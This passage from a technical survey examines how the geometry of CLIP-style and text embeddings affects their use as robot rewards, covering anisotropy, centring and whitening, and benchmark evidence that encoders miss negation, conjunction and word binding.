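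| Image | Embedding | Cosine with "the cube is larger" | Cosine with "the arm avoids the wall" | Cosine with "the cube is larger" after subtracting (2, 0, 0, 0) from the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arm lifts the larger cube | (1, 1, 0, 2) | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| arm avoids the wall | (2, 0, 1, 2) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0 |

Both images get the right caption. But if "the cube is larger" is the reward, the image of the arm avoiding the wall scores higher than the other image (0.60 to 0.55) because its vector contains more of the component that all sentences share. Subtracting that component from the sentence vector corrects the order.

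The shared component would do no harm if every image contained the same amount of it. Herman (2026), in *Closed Forms and Synthetic Twins*, proves a version of this for document search: if all embeddings contain the same amount of a common direction, that direction cannot change an exact ranking by dot products. A fixed camera and background may bring a robot's states closer to this condition, but nothing guarantees it.

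Dual encoders add a complication, because their image and text embeddings occupy separate cones. Researchers call the distance between the two the modality gap. Let an image vector be s = m_I + u and a sentence vector g = m_T + v, where m_I is the average image and m_T the average sentence. Then

$$s\cdot g = m_I\cdot m_T + m_I\cdot v + u\cdot m_T + u\cdot v$$

For a given sentence, the first two terms are the same for every image. The third, u·m_T, measures how well an image fits text in general, regardless of what the sentence says. Only u·v depends on both the image and the sentence.

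The gap keeps m_I·m_T low, so even a perfect match between picture and caption may have a low cosine. But that term is constant, so it does not affect which state scores higher. Most of the distortion in the ranking comes from u·m_T, and subtracting the average sentence from g removes it. Subtracting the average image from s removes only constants, so it leaves the ranking of states under one sentence unchanged unless one rescales the vectors afterwards. Captioning instead ranks sentences for one image, so the average image is the one to subtract. Goal-baseline regularisation at full strength also removes u·m_T, because it subtracts one sentence from another.

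The gap probably begins before training. The image and text encoders start from different random weights, and Godey and colleagues found that even untrained transformer layers tend towards anisotropy, so each encoder is likely to start with its own common direction. CLIP's training then puts little pressure on the gap to close, because its loss turns the cosines between one picture and many captions into probabilities that stay the same if a constant is added to every cosine.

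### Few directions or a large average?

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) tested when the cosine is a good way to compare sentences. The study used 19 text encoders, 19 similarity measures and seven datasets of sentence pairs with human ratings or labels. Parupudi called an encoder crowded if a single dimension held more than 1% of the variance, and well spread otherwise. For comparison, an even spread over 384 dimensions, the fewest of any encoder in the study, would give each dimension 0.26%. Nine encoders were crowded and ten were well spread.

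The best alternative to the cosine improved the rank correlation with the human labels by an average of 0.001 on the well-spread encoders and 0.055 on the crowded ones. One simple measure achieved most of the gain on the crowded encoders. It replaces each entry of a vector with its rank, so the largest entry counts only as the largest, however large it is.

To test whether the dominant directions were responsible, Parupudi removed the ten directions of greatest variance. On the crowded encoders, the cosine's correlation with the labels rose from 0.32 to 0.42, and the advantage of the alternatives shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank that advantage by only 10%. The crowded encoders still fell short of the well-spread encoders, which averaged 0.60 before any removal. On the well-spread encoders, removing the top directions lowered the cosine's correlation by 0.014, so those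 directions contained some useful information.

| Encoder | Average cosine | Variance in the largest dimension | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 41.1% | crowded |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.572 | 15.0% | crowded |
| E5-Mistral | 0.406 | 2.6% | crowded |
| multilingual BERT | 0.445 | 0.5% | well spread |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 0.018 | 0.4% | well spread |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.2% | well spread |

Most of the well-spread encoders had contrastive training, and most of the crowded ones did not. The two exceptions are E5-Mistral, which remained crowded despite contrastive training, and multilingual BERT, which was well spread without it. The alternatives helped E5-Mistral but not multilingual BERT, so in both cases the spread of the embeddings predicted the result better than the training did. However, this is only two encoders, and the 1% boundary is arbitrary.

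The E5-large row is the most informative for rewards. Two random sentences have a cosine of 0.70 in this encoder, yet no other measure beat the cosine by a useful margin. Across all 19 encoders, the average cosine predicted the gain from using another measure less well than the largest dimension's share of the variance did (a correlation of 0.69 against 0.95). This is plausible because a component that all sentences share equally raises all the cosines together without changing their order. But it doesn't show that E5-large is suitable for use as a reward, because the images or trajectories compared with a sentence may contain unequal amounts of the shared component. The study covers only comparisons between sentences, and neither T5 nor any dual encoder was among the 19.

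The table also shows why a cosine has no fixed meaning. A value of 0.7 is what E5-large gives two random sentences, while for all-MiniLM-L6 it would indicate a close relationship. Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS*, correct for this by rescaling:

$$\cos_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\cos - \cos_{\text{avg}}}{1 - \cos_{\text{avg}}}$$

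Rescaling cosine similarity sets the average for random sentence pairs to 0 and keeps the maximum at 1. If random pairs average 0.8, a cosine of 0.9 becomes 0.5. Rescaling makes encoders easier to compare, but it cannot improve a reward because it never changes which of two states scores higher.

Uncorrected cosines can also mislead researchers. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) examined a score for how coherent a network's internal features are. The score uses an encoder to measure the similarity of the images that activate a feature. It was highest with CLIP, lower with BLIP2 (another vision-language model) and lowest with DINOv3, and the encoders' anisotropy followed the same order.

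Reading meaning from cosines also faces more basic objections. The direction of a sentence's vector depends on how the software merges the token vectors, even within one model. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) compared the average of the token vectors with the vector of the special token that represents the whole sentence, and found them quite dissimilar in every BERT-style model it tested except RoBERTa. Parupudi also cites a 2024 proof by Harald Steck and colleagues that the cosines between embeddings from some linear models can be arbitrary.

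### Overlap between reasons when the trajectory encoder is trained

A trained trajectory encoder can work around a shared component, at a price. Suppose two reason vectors ψ₁ and ψ₂ have length 1 and cosine c, and the encoder has to give a trajectory a score of 1 along ψ₁ and 0 along ψ₂. The shortest embedding that achieves this is

$$\phi = \frac{\psi_1 - c\,\psi_2}{1-c^2}, \qquad \lVert\phi\rVert = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-c^2}}$$

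The shortest embedding φ that scores 1 along ψ₁ and 0 along ψ₂ has length 1 when the two reasons are orthogonal, 1.7 at c = 0.8 and 5 at c = 0.98. The encoder can therefore still separate the two reasons, but it needs longer embeddings to do so. A training step that moves φ along ψ₁ also raises the score along ψ₂ by c times as much, so training on one reason changes the scores for all the others, related or not.

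The shared component is also useful in Hwang and colleagues' method, because it helps keep ψ·θ, the dot product of the reason and the task description, positive. Subtracting it could undo this. If ψ were (2, 1, 0) and θ were (2, 0, 1), subtracting (2, 0, 0) from both would reduce ψ·θ from 4 to 0, and the reason would have no effect. Hwang and colleagues don't describe such a subtraction, and adding one without checking the sign of ψ·θ could make the method worse.

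### Centring, whitening and contrastive training

Centring means subtracting the average vector of a collection of sentences from each of them, and the result depends on which sentences are in the collection. Centring (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1) on their own average gives (0, 0.5, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5), which makes two unrelated reasons exact opposites. A larger collection avoids this, but a narrow one can remove the concept itself. When Ceccherini and colleagues subtracted the average of each accounting category, the average cosine within categories fell from 0.48 to almost 0. Subtracting a category's own average almost always causes such a drop, but it also removes what the category's members have in common. Similarly, subtracting the average of sentences that are all about size would remove much of "larger".

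Subtracting the vector of a chosen text is more selective. *CASE* (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, 2025) compares sentences in one respect at a time, such as the colour of a dress, and subtracts the vector of the phrase that names that respect. With one encoder, subtraction raised the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.06 to 0.15. With the strongest encoder, it raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.38 under one prompt but lowered it from 0.22 to 0.17 under another.

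Whitening goes further than centring and also equalises the variance in all directions. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) gives the formula for a common version, where μ is the average vector and Σ the covariance matrix:

$$z = \Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu)$$

Whitening divides a vector's component along each principal direction by the standard deviation in that direction. If the variance is 4 along one direction and 0.01 along another, whitening halves the first component and multiplies the second by 10, even if the second contains only noise. A small set of reasons is too small to estimate the covariance matrix. Fifteen sentences vary in at most 14 directions, and whitening would have to divide by zero in all the others, so a designer needs a much larger collection of text.

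Making the vectors more even does not reliably make them more useful. In *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024), whitening raised the IsoScore of embeddings from the language model LLaMA2 from near 0 to near 1, but performance did not necessarily improve. In Herman's search experiments, whitening embeddings from the encoder BGE-large replaced an average of 62% of each query's ten nearest documents. That figure does not measure whether the new neighbours are worse.

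Encoders without fine-tuning tend to gain the most from such corrections. *Isotropy Matters* (2024) found that full whitening greatly improved code search with two untuned models but made a fine-tuned CodeBERT and CodeT5+ worse on most datasets. A softer version, which adds a constant to every variance before dividing, helped in almost every case. With a constant of 0.25, the faint direction in the example above would grow relative to the dominant one by a factor of 4 instead of 20. *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space* (2021) reports a similar pattern for BERT after fine-tuning for sentence similarity. Centring raised its score from 84.4 to 84.9, while a stronger correction spread the embeddings much more evenly across directions but lowered the score to 82.1.

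Contrastive training changes the encoder instead of correcting its output. *Unveiling Key Aspects of Fine-Tuning in Sentence Embeddings* (2024) tracked BERT during this training and found two phases. The first spread the sentence vectors apart, including those of pairs with related meanings. The second moved those pairs partly back together while keeping the overall spread. Unlike centring and whitening, contrastive training uses examples of which sentences have related meanings, so it can learn which differences to keep. This probably explains why it brought T5's cosines so much closer to human similarity ratings.

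## Does the vector register "not", "and" and "or"?

Annotators' reasons often mention something a robot should avoid. An annotator might prefer a recording "because the arm does not touch the glass", and a faithful vector for that reason would give lower scores to recordings in which the arm touches it. But the reason shares most of its words with "the arm touches the glass", and many encoders give the two similar vectors. Negation blindness means that a score does not fall, or tends to rise, when a sentence denies a concept instead of asserting it. A reward function with this flaw could reward the robot for touching the glass.

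### How CLIP ranks pictures for "no X"

In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a small CLIP model on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object. They ranked the photographs by cosine similarity to "a X" and again by similarity to "no X", where X was a kind of object. Ideally the second ranking would reverse the first, for a rank correlation of −1. The actual correlation was 0.94, compared with 0.95 for a trivial rewording and 0.27 for unrelated queries.

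With "a X", the model scored a photograph that contained the object above one that didn't 88% of the time. With "no X", it should have scored the photograph without the object higher, but it did so only 11.2% of the time. Ignoring the word "no" completely would have given about 12%, so the word had almost no effect.

Fine-tuning did not fix this in the five CLIP variants Alshehri and colleagues tested, which other researchers had trained to handle negation or sentence structure better. Alshehri and colleagues also gave each model single photographs and had it choose between an affirmative and a negated caption, such as "bicycle" and "no bicycle". Chance is 50% in both columns.

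| Model | Picks the right caption for a picture | Ranks pictures without X higher for "no X" |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 58.0% | 11.2% |
| NegCLIP | 66.0% | 9.3% |
| CoN-CLIP | 67.7% | 17.2% |
| CLIP-NegFull | 73.7% | 12.7% |
| NegationCLIP | 76.3% | 19.0% |
| NegCLIP-NegFull | 77.3% | 10.9% |

The two columns differ because they measure different comparisons. Let s be the vector of a picture, x the vector of "X" and n the vector of "no X". Choosing a caption depends on the sign of s·n − s·x for one picture, whereas a reward ranks many pictures by s·n alone. Fine-tuning can make that sign correct more often while s·n still rises whenever the object appears. A designer who checks a model on a captioning benchmark could therefore conclude that it handles negation and still get an inverted reward. The newer SigLIP 2 picked the right caption 59.7% of the time, hardly more often than CLIP, but the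 ranking test did not include it.

### Why "not" barely changes the ranking

To find out whether the text encoder ignores negation or merely represents it weakly, Alshehri and colleagues split the vector of a negated sentence into a part along the concept's vector and a remainder r at right angles to it:

$$n = a\,x + r, \qquad s\cdot n = a\,(s\cdot x) + s\cdot r$$

The reported difference between the embeddings of "not X" and "X" has 31% of the length of an embedding. For embeddings of length 1, the concept part's coefficient a is about 0.95 and the remainder r has a length of about 0.31. Because a is positive, the concept part still rewards the presence of the object. The ranking can flip only if the remainder outweighs the concept part.

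Suppose, with invented numbers, that touching the glass raises s·x from 0.22 to 0.28 and lowers s·r from 0.01 to −0.02. The picture with contact then scores 0.246 and the correct picture, without contact, scores only 0.219, even though its remainder term is higher. Multiplying the remainder by 3 would change the scores to 0.206 and 0.239, which would rank the pictures correctly.

Alshehri and colleagues tried such amplification on the COCO photographs. The negated sentence ranked pairs correctly 12% of the time without it, and amplifying the remainder raised this to 66%. The text encoder therefore represents negation, but too weakly to change the ranking. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) came to a similar conclusion and made CLIP more sensitive to negation by shifting the text encoder's internal vectors along a negation direction.

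How much the remainder matters depends on its share of the variance in the scores, which Alshehri and colleagues call the operator gain, G. If the two parts of the score are independent and normally distributed, the remainder reverses the order of two pictures with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{1-G}$$

At G = 0.1, about 10% of pairs change order. The formula is only a rough guide because the parts are not quite independent (their absolute correlation averaged about 0.31).

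Even when amplified, the signal puts only 66% of the pairs in the right order, and the remainder for negation beat only about 80% of random directions at right angles to the concept. The remainders for different objects were similar, with an average cosine of 0.65. But when the researchers used one object's remainder to rank pictures for another object, average accuracy fell from 65% to 51%. The part of the remainder that all negated sentences share therefore doesn't identify the missing object. Adding the same vector v to every negated sentence changes each picture's score by s·v, whatever the sentence denies.

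Accuracy also depends on how the negation is phrased. The remainder of "not a X" ranked pictures correctly 65% of the time, compared with 59% for "without a X", 55% for "lacking a X" and 53% for "no X". The polarity test in the table used "no X", which scored lowest.

These results also matter for the choice of baseline sentence. A reward that subtracts one sentence from another, such as goal-baseline regularisation at full strength, ranks pictures by s·g − s·b. If the goal g is "not X" and the baseline b is "X", the concept part largely cancels, whereas a neutral baseline such as "a photo" would leave most of it in place. Alshehri and colleagues found that subtracting "X" from "not X" ranked pictures correctly 70% of the time. Scoring "X" and reversing the sign outside the encoder did better, at 88.7%.

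### How CLIP combines two concepts

A reason can also join two requirements, as in "the arm holds the cup and avoids the wall". For a query about two objects A and B, Alshehri and colleagues projected the sentence's vector onto the plane spanned by the vectors of "a A" and "a B". The two objects received almost equal weights, whichever word joined them:

| Query | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|
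| A and B | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| A or B | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| neither A nor B | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| A but not B | 0.59 | 0.41 |

The score is close to an average of the scores for the two objects. In the last row, the negated object still has a positive share of 0.41. Swapping "and" for "or" hardly changed the ranking of pictures (a correlation of about 0.93), but replacing one of the objects changed it much more.

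Averaging works when each concept is simply present or absent and contributes the same amount. A picture with both concepts then scores highest, which is correct for "and" and also satisfies "or" unless the speaker means "one but not both". Averaging causes problems when a high score on one concept can make up for a low score on the other. Suppose one state scores 0.32 for holding the cup and 0.16 for avoiding the wall, while another scores 0.23 for each. The average ranks the first state higher, 0.24 to 0.23. A strict "and" uses the weaker of the two scores and ranks the second state higher, 0.23 to 0.16.

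CLIP's scores for "A and B" correlated more strongly with the average of its scores for "A" and "B" (0.82) than with the lower of the two (0.74). Photographs with both objects had the highest average score for only 60% of object pairs. All ten of the highest-scoring photographs for "cat and dog" contained both animals, but none of the top ten for "stop sign and bus" contained both objects. For "car and cow", five of the top ten lacked one of the two, even though the score separated correct from incorrect photographs well overall (AUC 0.92). Such mistakes matter for a reward because training pushes a policy toward the highest scores.

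"Neither A nor B" was the worst case. Photographs with neither object never had the highest average score for any pair. Amplifying the remainder didn't help, because it pointed the wrong way and ranked the correct pictures higher only 17% of the time. The remainder scored photographs with both objects highest and those with neither lowest, so it seems to register that the objects are prominent instead of absent. Splitting the phrase into "not A and not B" made almost no difference.

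These findings concern one or two objects in photographs, but touching is a relation between an arm and a glass, and both are probably visible whether or not they touch. The vector for "does not touch the glass" might therefore score touching and not touching almost the same, instead of scoring touching much higher. A policy could then raise its reward in irrelevant ways, such as making the glass easier to see.

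### NegBench and larger models

A broader benchmark gives similar results. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) built NegBench from photographs, videos and chest X-rays. It has 18 task variations and about 79,000 examples. A language model rephrased many of the captions so the negations would sound natural instead of following a fixed template.

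One NegBench task adds a statement about a missing object to an ordinary caption, and the model must then find the matching picture. On COCO, the share of searches with the right picture in the top five fell by 6.8 to 7.7 percentage points for three CLIP models. The test is mild because the original caption often suffices to find the picture. The drop was up to 23 points on synthetic pairs of pictures that differed in whether one object was present.

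The other task is multiple choice, with four captions that say different objects are present or absent. CLIP scored 39% on COCO, the best result among the models tested, while guessing would give 25%. On another photograph collection, VOC2007, CLIP answered 82% of questions correctly when the right caption was affirmative but only 3% when it was a negation. The 3% is far below chance because the wrong options included captions that denied objects that were in the picture. For a photograph of a cat, CLIP gives "this image does not include a cat" a higher score because it contains the word "cat".

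Alhamoud and colleagues compared CLIP models with 86 million, 307 million and 632 million parameters and found that the larger models handled negation no better. SigLIP and another recent encoder, AIMV2, did not outperform the original CLIP either. Alshehri and colleagues later ran the COCO questions on SigLIP 2, which scored only 27.2%. These results suggest that a designer cannot count on a larger encoder to fix negation, even though only the largest CLIP model worked for the kneeling humanoid.

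Alhamoud and colleagues suspect that the cause is a lack of negation in the training captions, so they generated tens of millions of captions that mention missing objects and fine-tuned CLIP on them. Its multiple-choice accuracy rose from 39.2% to 54.4%. In a separate run that used only the new search-style captions, its success rate at finding pictures from negated captions rose from 48.0% to 57.8%. But fine-tuning on the original captions of the same picture collection raised that rate to 54.5%, so negation accounts for only about a third of the gain. The model that scored 54.4% on multiple choice is CLIP-NegFull in the table above, and it still ranked pictures the wrong way round for "no X".

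Encoders that match text with sound have the same weakness. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) compared how two such models scored recordings for affirmative and negated queries. The score margins for the two kinds of query had a correlation of 0.76 in CLAP and 0.94 in WAVE-7B. In WAVE-7B, negating a concept changed the text embedding only 12% as much as replacing it with another concept.

### Text encoders and embedding models built on language models

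Text-only encoders might handle negation better, since their training data contains many more sentences in which "not" matters. NegBench offers some support for this. Alhamoud and colleagues plotted embeddings of affirmative and negated captions. CLIP's embeddings of the two types overlapped, while those from a text-only sentence transformer separated by both object and negation.

Yet a sentence and its negation can be separable and still lie close together. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. The encoder bge-base gave the paraphrase a cosine similarity of 0.88 and the negation 0.96. Cao repeated the comparison on a standard collection of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, using software to negate the first sentence of each pair. When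 people rated the original pair as roughly similar (0.6 to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), the first sentence was closer to its negation than to its partner in 52% of cases. For pairs rated above 0.8, the partner was closer in 77% of cases.

Cao argues that these encoders prioritise topic over negation, which is often useful. Someone searching for articles on whether polar bear DNA helps against obesity probably also wants the ones that deny it. Giving more weight to the dimensions that distinguish negations from paraphrases improved results on negation tasks, again without retraining the encoder. The need for separate weights suggests that no single cosine suits both topic search and negation tasks.

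Training can change the encoder more directly. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, had GPT-3.5 write negated and hedged versions of 31,000 sentences. A hedge, such as "probably", expresses uncertainty. They then trained MPNet, a popular sentence encoder, to put each sentence closer to its hedged versions than to its negations. The table gives the cosine between "Global warming is real" and each of three other sentences.

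| Claim about global warming | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| it is a hoax | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| the evidence for it is too thin | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| it is undoubtedly real | 0.78 | 0.85 |

Before this training, the claim that global warming is a hoax was closer to the original sentence than the emphatic agreement was. Afterwards, the agreement was closer. It begins with "There is no doubt", so the encoder had not simply learned to push away every sentence with a negative word. But the training also lowered the average score on 56 general datasets from 58.8 to 57.1, and the document search score from 43.1 to 35.8.

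Truong and colleagues also used NevIR, a benchmark of document pairs that differ only in a negation. Each pair comes with two queries, one for each document, and counts as correct only if the encoder ranks the matching document higher for both queries. Random ranking succeeds on 25% of pairs. The original MPNet scored 8.1% and the retrained one 40.6%. An embedding model based on T5 scored 14.6%, even though its developers had fine-tuned it on negation examples.

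An encoder can score below 25% without reversing negation. If it represents the two queries almost identically, it ranks the same document first for both, so it gets one query right and one wrong. Its accuracy is then 50% on single queries but 0 on pairs. NevIR therefore detects insensitivity to negation, whereas the COCO ranking test can detect an inverted reward.

Newer embedding models are built from large language models, but this has not reliably solved the problem with negation. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) tested several of them and found that one, GritLM, improved on earlier encoders. Only models that process the query and documents together did reasonably well on both NevIR and a second benchmark about exclusion. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) found that negations and antonyms moved sentence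 vectors less than expected in both older encoders and language models.

*Preference Is Not Position* (Bian, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) ranked NevIR documents using a score weighted 70% on a Qwen3-series embedding and 30% on two word-based methods. This score ordered the documents correctly for both queries in 10.8% of pairs. Reranking the top 20 documents with a language model that read the query and each document together raised this to 59.0%. The word-based methods may have contributed to the low initial result, so it doesn't test the embedding alone.

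*Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang et al., 2026) tested Qwen3-Embedding-8B on its own. A language model edited documents so that each contradicted a claim it had originally supported, which produced about 63,000 pairs. When the edit changed less than 2% of the text, the embedding model scored the original higher in 58% of cases. BM25, a method that counts matching words, did so in 84%. The edits changed the embedding scores very little, by a median of about 0.01. But the queries described topics instead of asserting the claims, and a document that denies a claim can be just as relevant to its topic. A result near 50% is therefore weaker evidence that the model misses contradictions than it would be for a query such as "the arm does not touch the glass".

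Negation also has a weak effect in generative language models. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that most models answered affirmative prompts almost perfectly but did much worse on negated ones, with Qwen3 getting 55.7% right. Negation still shifted the models' output probabilities consistently in the right direction, but often not far enough to change the answer. This resembles CLIP's weak remainder, although these models produce words rather than sentence vectors.

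### What happens when the wording is matched

Comparisons between negations and paraphrases are biased because people usually negate a sentence by changing a word or two, but paraphrase it by replacing most of the words. An encoder that responds to both wording and meaning will often place the negation closer than the paraphrase to the original sentence, even if it registers the negation well.

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) measured this bias with Jaccard overlap, which is the number of distinct words or word pieces that two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. Overlap with the original instruction was about 0.72 for natural reversals and about 0.06 for faithful rewrites. Comparing these two groups made the encoders look worse than chance at telling reversals from rewrites. In 13 of 18 comparisons the AUC was 0, meaning every reversal had a higher cosine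 with the original than every rewrite did.

Frias then built a corpus in which reversals and faithful versions both came in close and distant wordings. When both had an overlap of about 0.72, the two strongest encoder configurations, bge and mxbai, ranked faithful versions above reversals by cosine with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90, depending on the task. Other configurations were near chance. Across all configurations and both tasks, 8 of the 18 matched comparisons were significantly better than chance.

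This is good evidence that some text encoders register reversals, and that comparisons such as the one with the polar bear understate how well they do so. The bge and mxbai encoders both placed the negation closer than the paraphrase in that example. But the test was small, with only 10 pairs per task for each combination of wording and meaning, all labelled by one annotator. The nine configurations came from seven trained models, and the texts were mostly short instructions from a single project. For bge's best result, an AUC of 0.90, the confidence interval ran from 0.73 to 1.00.

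Matching the wording also doesn't remove the practical problem for a reward. It shows that reversing a sentence's meaning can move its vector further than a harmless edit of similar size, but the reversed sentence may still have a cosine of 0.95 with the original. A reward that uses the vector as an axis depends on that cosine, regardless of how the reversal compares with paraphrases.

### Can one vector represent logic at all?

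Some researchers argue that better training could never fully solve the problem. *SpaceVLM* (2025) points out that countless pictures satisfy "not a photo of a cat", so no single point in the embedding space can represent them all. *On the Potential of CLIP for Compositional Logical Reasoning* (Brody, 2023) proves a more precise result about any model that scores pictures against descriptions by cosine similarity.

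Brody requires the cosine to be exactly 1 when a description is true of a picture and −1 when it is false. Every description must be true of some picture and false of another, and every picture must have at least one true and one false description. The descriptions must also include combinations made with "not", "and" and "or".

This is impossible for any model, even with only two pictures, one of a cat without a dog and one of a dog without a cat. "A cat" is true of the cat picture, so their vectors must point the same way. "A cat or a dog" is true of both pictures, so its vector must point the same way as both picture vectors. All four vectors therefore point the same way, and the cosine between "a cat" and the dog picture is 1. But "a cat" is false of the dog picture, so that cosine must also be −1.

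Brody leaves open what happens when the scores only have to be approximately right, but the same argument covers part of that case. Suppose true descriptions must lie within an angle θ of the picture and false ones within θ of the opposite direction. Then "a cat" is within θ of the cat picture, which is within θ of "a cat or a dog", which is within θ of the dog picture. The angle between "a cat" and the dog picture is therefore at most 3θ. But "a cat" is false of the dog picture, so the angle must also be at least 180° − θ. Both conditions cannot hold if θ is below 45°, which corresponds to a cosine above 0.71.

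Real dual encoders are far from meeting these requirements. According to Alshehri and colleagues, the median cosine between a photograph and an object in it is about 0.22 for CLIP and 0.05 for SigLIP 2. A reward also needs only a sensible ranking, not exact truth values. One vector can provide that ranking for a single negated concept. If x ranks pictures with a cat above pictures without one 88% of the time, −x reverses every comparison and ranks the pictures without a cat higher 88% of the time. The proof and the argument in *SpaceVLM* therefore do not show that a single vector must fail as a reward for "no cat".

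CLIP's training helps explain why the vector for "no cat" isn't −x, where x is the vector for "cat". Training gives a caption a high cosine with its own picture. Since x usually has a positive cosine with pictures, −x would have a negative one even with pictures that have no cat, and would score below nearly every other caption. A vector close to the other captions about cats avoids this problem, and adds little to the training loss if training rarely includes captions that deny something.

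### Who determines the sign of the reward

When the encoders are frozen, training the policy does not correct errors in the sentence vector. If CLIP ignores the "not" in "the arm does not touch the glass", as it can ignore the "no" in "no X", the policy receives the highest reward when the image looks like an arm touching a glass. More training makes the policy better at producing such images. Describing the desired state affirmatively, as in "the arm is beside the glass", avoids the negation but may not exclude every kind of contact.

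Preference labels can fix the sign when the trajectory encoder is trained, as they could for the paraphrase "smaller cube is not picked" in Hwang and colleagues' method. Similar vectors for "touches the glass" and "does not touch the glass" can even help here, because they make it unlikely that adding "not" to the reason will change the sign of its dot product with the task description.

The labels are less helpful when a sentence and its negation both serve as reasons. One annotator may prefer a recording of window cleaning because the arm touches the glass, while another prefers a recording of table setting because it does not. If the two reason vectors have length 1 and cosine c, the shortest trajectory embedding that scores 1 along one and −1 along the other has length

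$$\lVert\phi\rVert = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1-c}}$$

The magnification factor is 1.4 when the vectors are orthogonal and 6.3 when their cosine is 0.95. Magnifying the small difference between the two vectors also magnifies any irrelevant difference in wording.

The problem of the frozen case recurs with new task descriptions, because training included no labels for them. If the text encoder gives "carry the cup without touching the glass" and "carry the cup while touching the glass" nearly the same vector, the two tasks will usually get nearly the same reward.

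## Does the vector keep track of which word goes with which?

Two instructions can also describe different states without a "not" in either. "The red cube is on the blue plate" and "the blue cube is on the red plate" use the same words, and only the order shows which colour belongs to which object. Linking a property to the right object is called binding. An encoder shows bag-of-words behaviour if its scores depend on which words are present and very little on how they combine.

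The simplest sentence encoder has this flaw because it adds up a fixed vector for each word, and addition ignores order. Both sentences therefore get the same total. Averaging doesn't help, since it only divides both totals by eight. Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, proves more generally that if the text encoder responds only to which words occur, every image scores the same with both sentences, however good the image encoder is.

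An encoder can avoid this by multiplying before it adds. Let red and cube be 1, and blue and plate be −1. Adding the four numbers gives 0 for both sentences. Multiplying each colour by its object first gives 1 + 1 = 2 for the red cube and blue plate, and −1 − 1 = −2 for the blue cube and red plate. Modern text encoders can learn such products because each token's vector depends on the tokens around it, but they are not guaranteed to.

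A bag of words is good enough for some robots. If the table holds only a red cube and a blue plate, there is only one way to match the colours to the objects, so the vector only has to distinguish "on" from "beside". If there is also a blue cube and a red plate, the vector has to encode which colour goes with which object.

### The first tests, and a flaw in some of them

For *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), four experts put together 400 examples. Each example has two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "a lightbulb surrounding some plants" and "some plants surrounding a lightbulb". The table shows how often CLIP and a group of crowdworkers got both halves of an example right.

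| | Right caption for both pictures | Right picture for both captions | All four comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| crowdworkers | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| CLIP | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
| random scores | 25% | 25% | 16.7% |

The middle column matters most for rewards, because a reward compares different pictures with the same sentence. CLIP and all the other models in the study scored below chance there. As with the negation benchmark NevIR, scores this low can simply mean that the models hardly distinguished the two captions. CLIP never chose the right photograph for both captions when the two photographs came from the same series, with similar people, background and lighting. Frames from a robot's fixed camera resemble such a series.

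Winoground is small, and some of its examples are hard for other reasons. According to an analysis cited in *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023), 19.5% require complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual text. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced a much larger benchmark, ARO, with over 50,000 cases. In its attribution test, a model chooses between a correct caption, such as "the crouched cat and the open door", and one that swaps the two adjectives. CLIP was right 62% of the time, where chance is 50%. It scored 63% in the relation test, which swaps the two objects in captions such as "the horse is eating the grass". In the word-order tests, the model chooses between the original caption and four scrambled versions. CLIP scored 46% on one photograph collection and 59% on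 another, where chance is 20%.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also shuffled the words of every caption in two standard image-search datasets. Most models found the right pictures almost as often as before. A list of the things in a picture is usually enough to identify it, because few pictures in these datasets differ only in how the same things are arranged. CLIP's training is essentially the same search task, so it does little to teach the model word order. The researchers also fine-tuned CLIP with swapped captions added as wrong answers. The resulting model, NegCLIP, had higher scores of 71% on attribution, 81% on relations, and 86% and 91% on the two word-order tests.

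Some of that improvement may have had nothing to do with the pictures. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, pointed out that grass doesn't eat horses and that scrambled captions are ungrammatical, so a model can often reject the wrong caption without looking. They tried two text-only models, one that rates plausibility and one that checks grammar. These "blind" models beat the best of 17 CLIP models on 9 of 10 existing benchmark tasks. (Winoground's pairs don't have this weakness, because each caption is correct for one of the pictures.)

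For their own benchmark, SugarCrepe, the researchers had ChatGPT write fluent, plausible captions that were meant to be wrong, and people removed any that were true. The researchers then selected examples so that the two text-only models favoured the wrong caption as often as the right one. On the resulting 7,512 examples, fine-tuning with swapped captions helped much less than it had seemed to on the older benchmarks.

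### Current scores

*CompoSET* (2026) reports recent scores for CLIP and SigLIP 2. ColorSwap is closest to the example of the cube and the plate, because its captions swap colour words. What's Up tests spatial relations such as "on".

| | Winoground | ColorSwap | What's Up | SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
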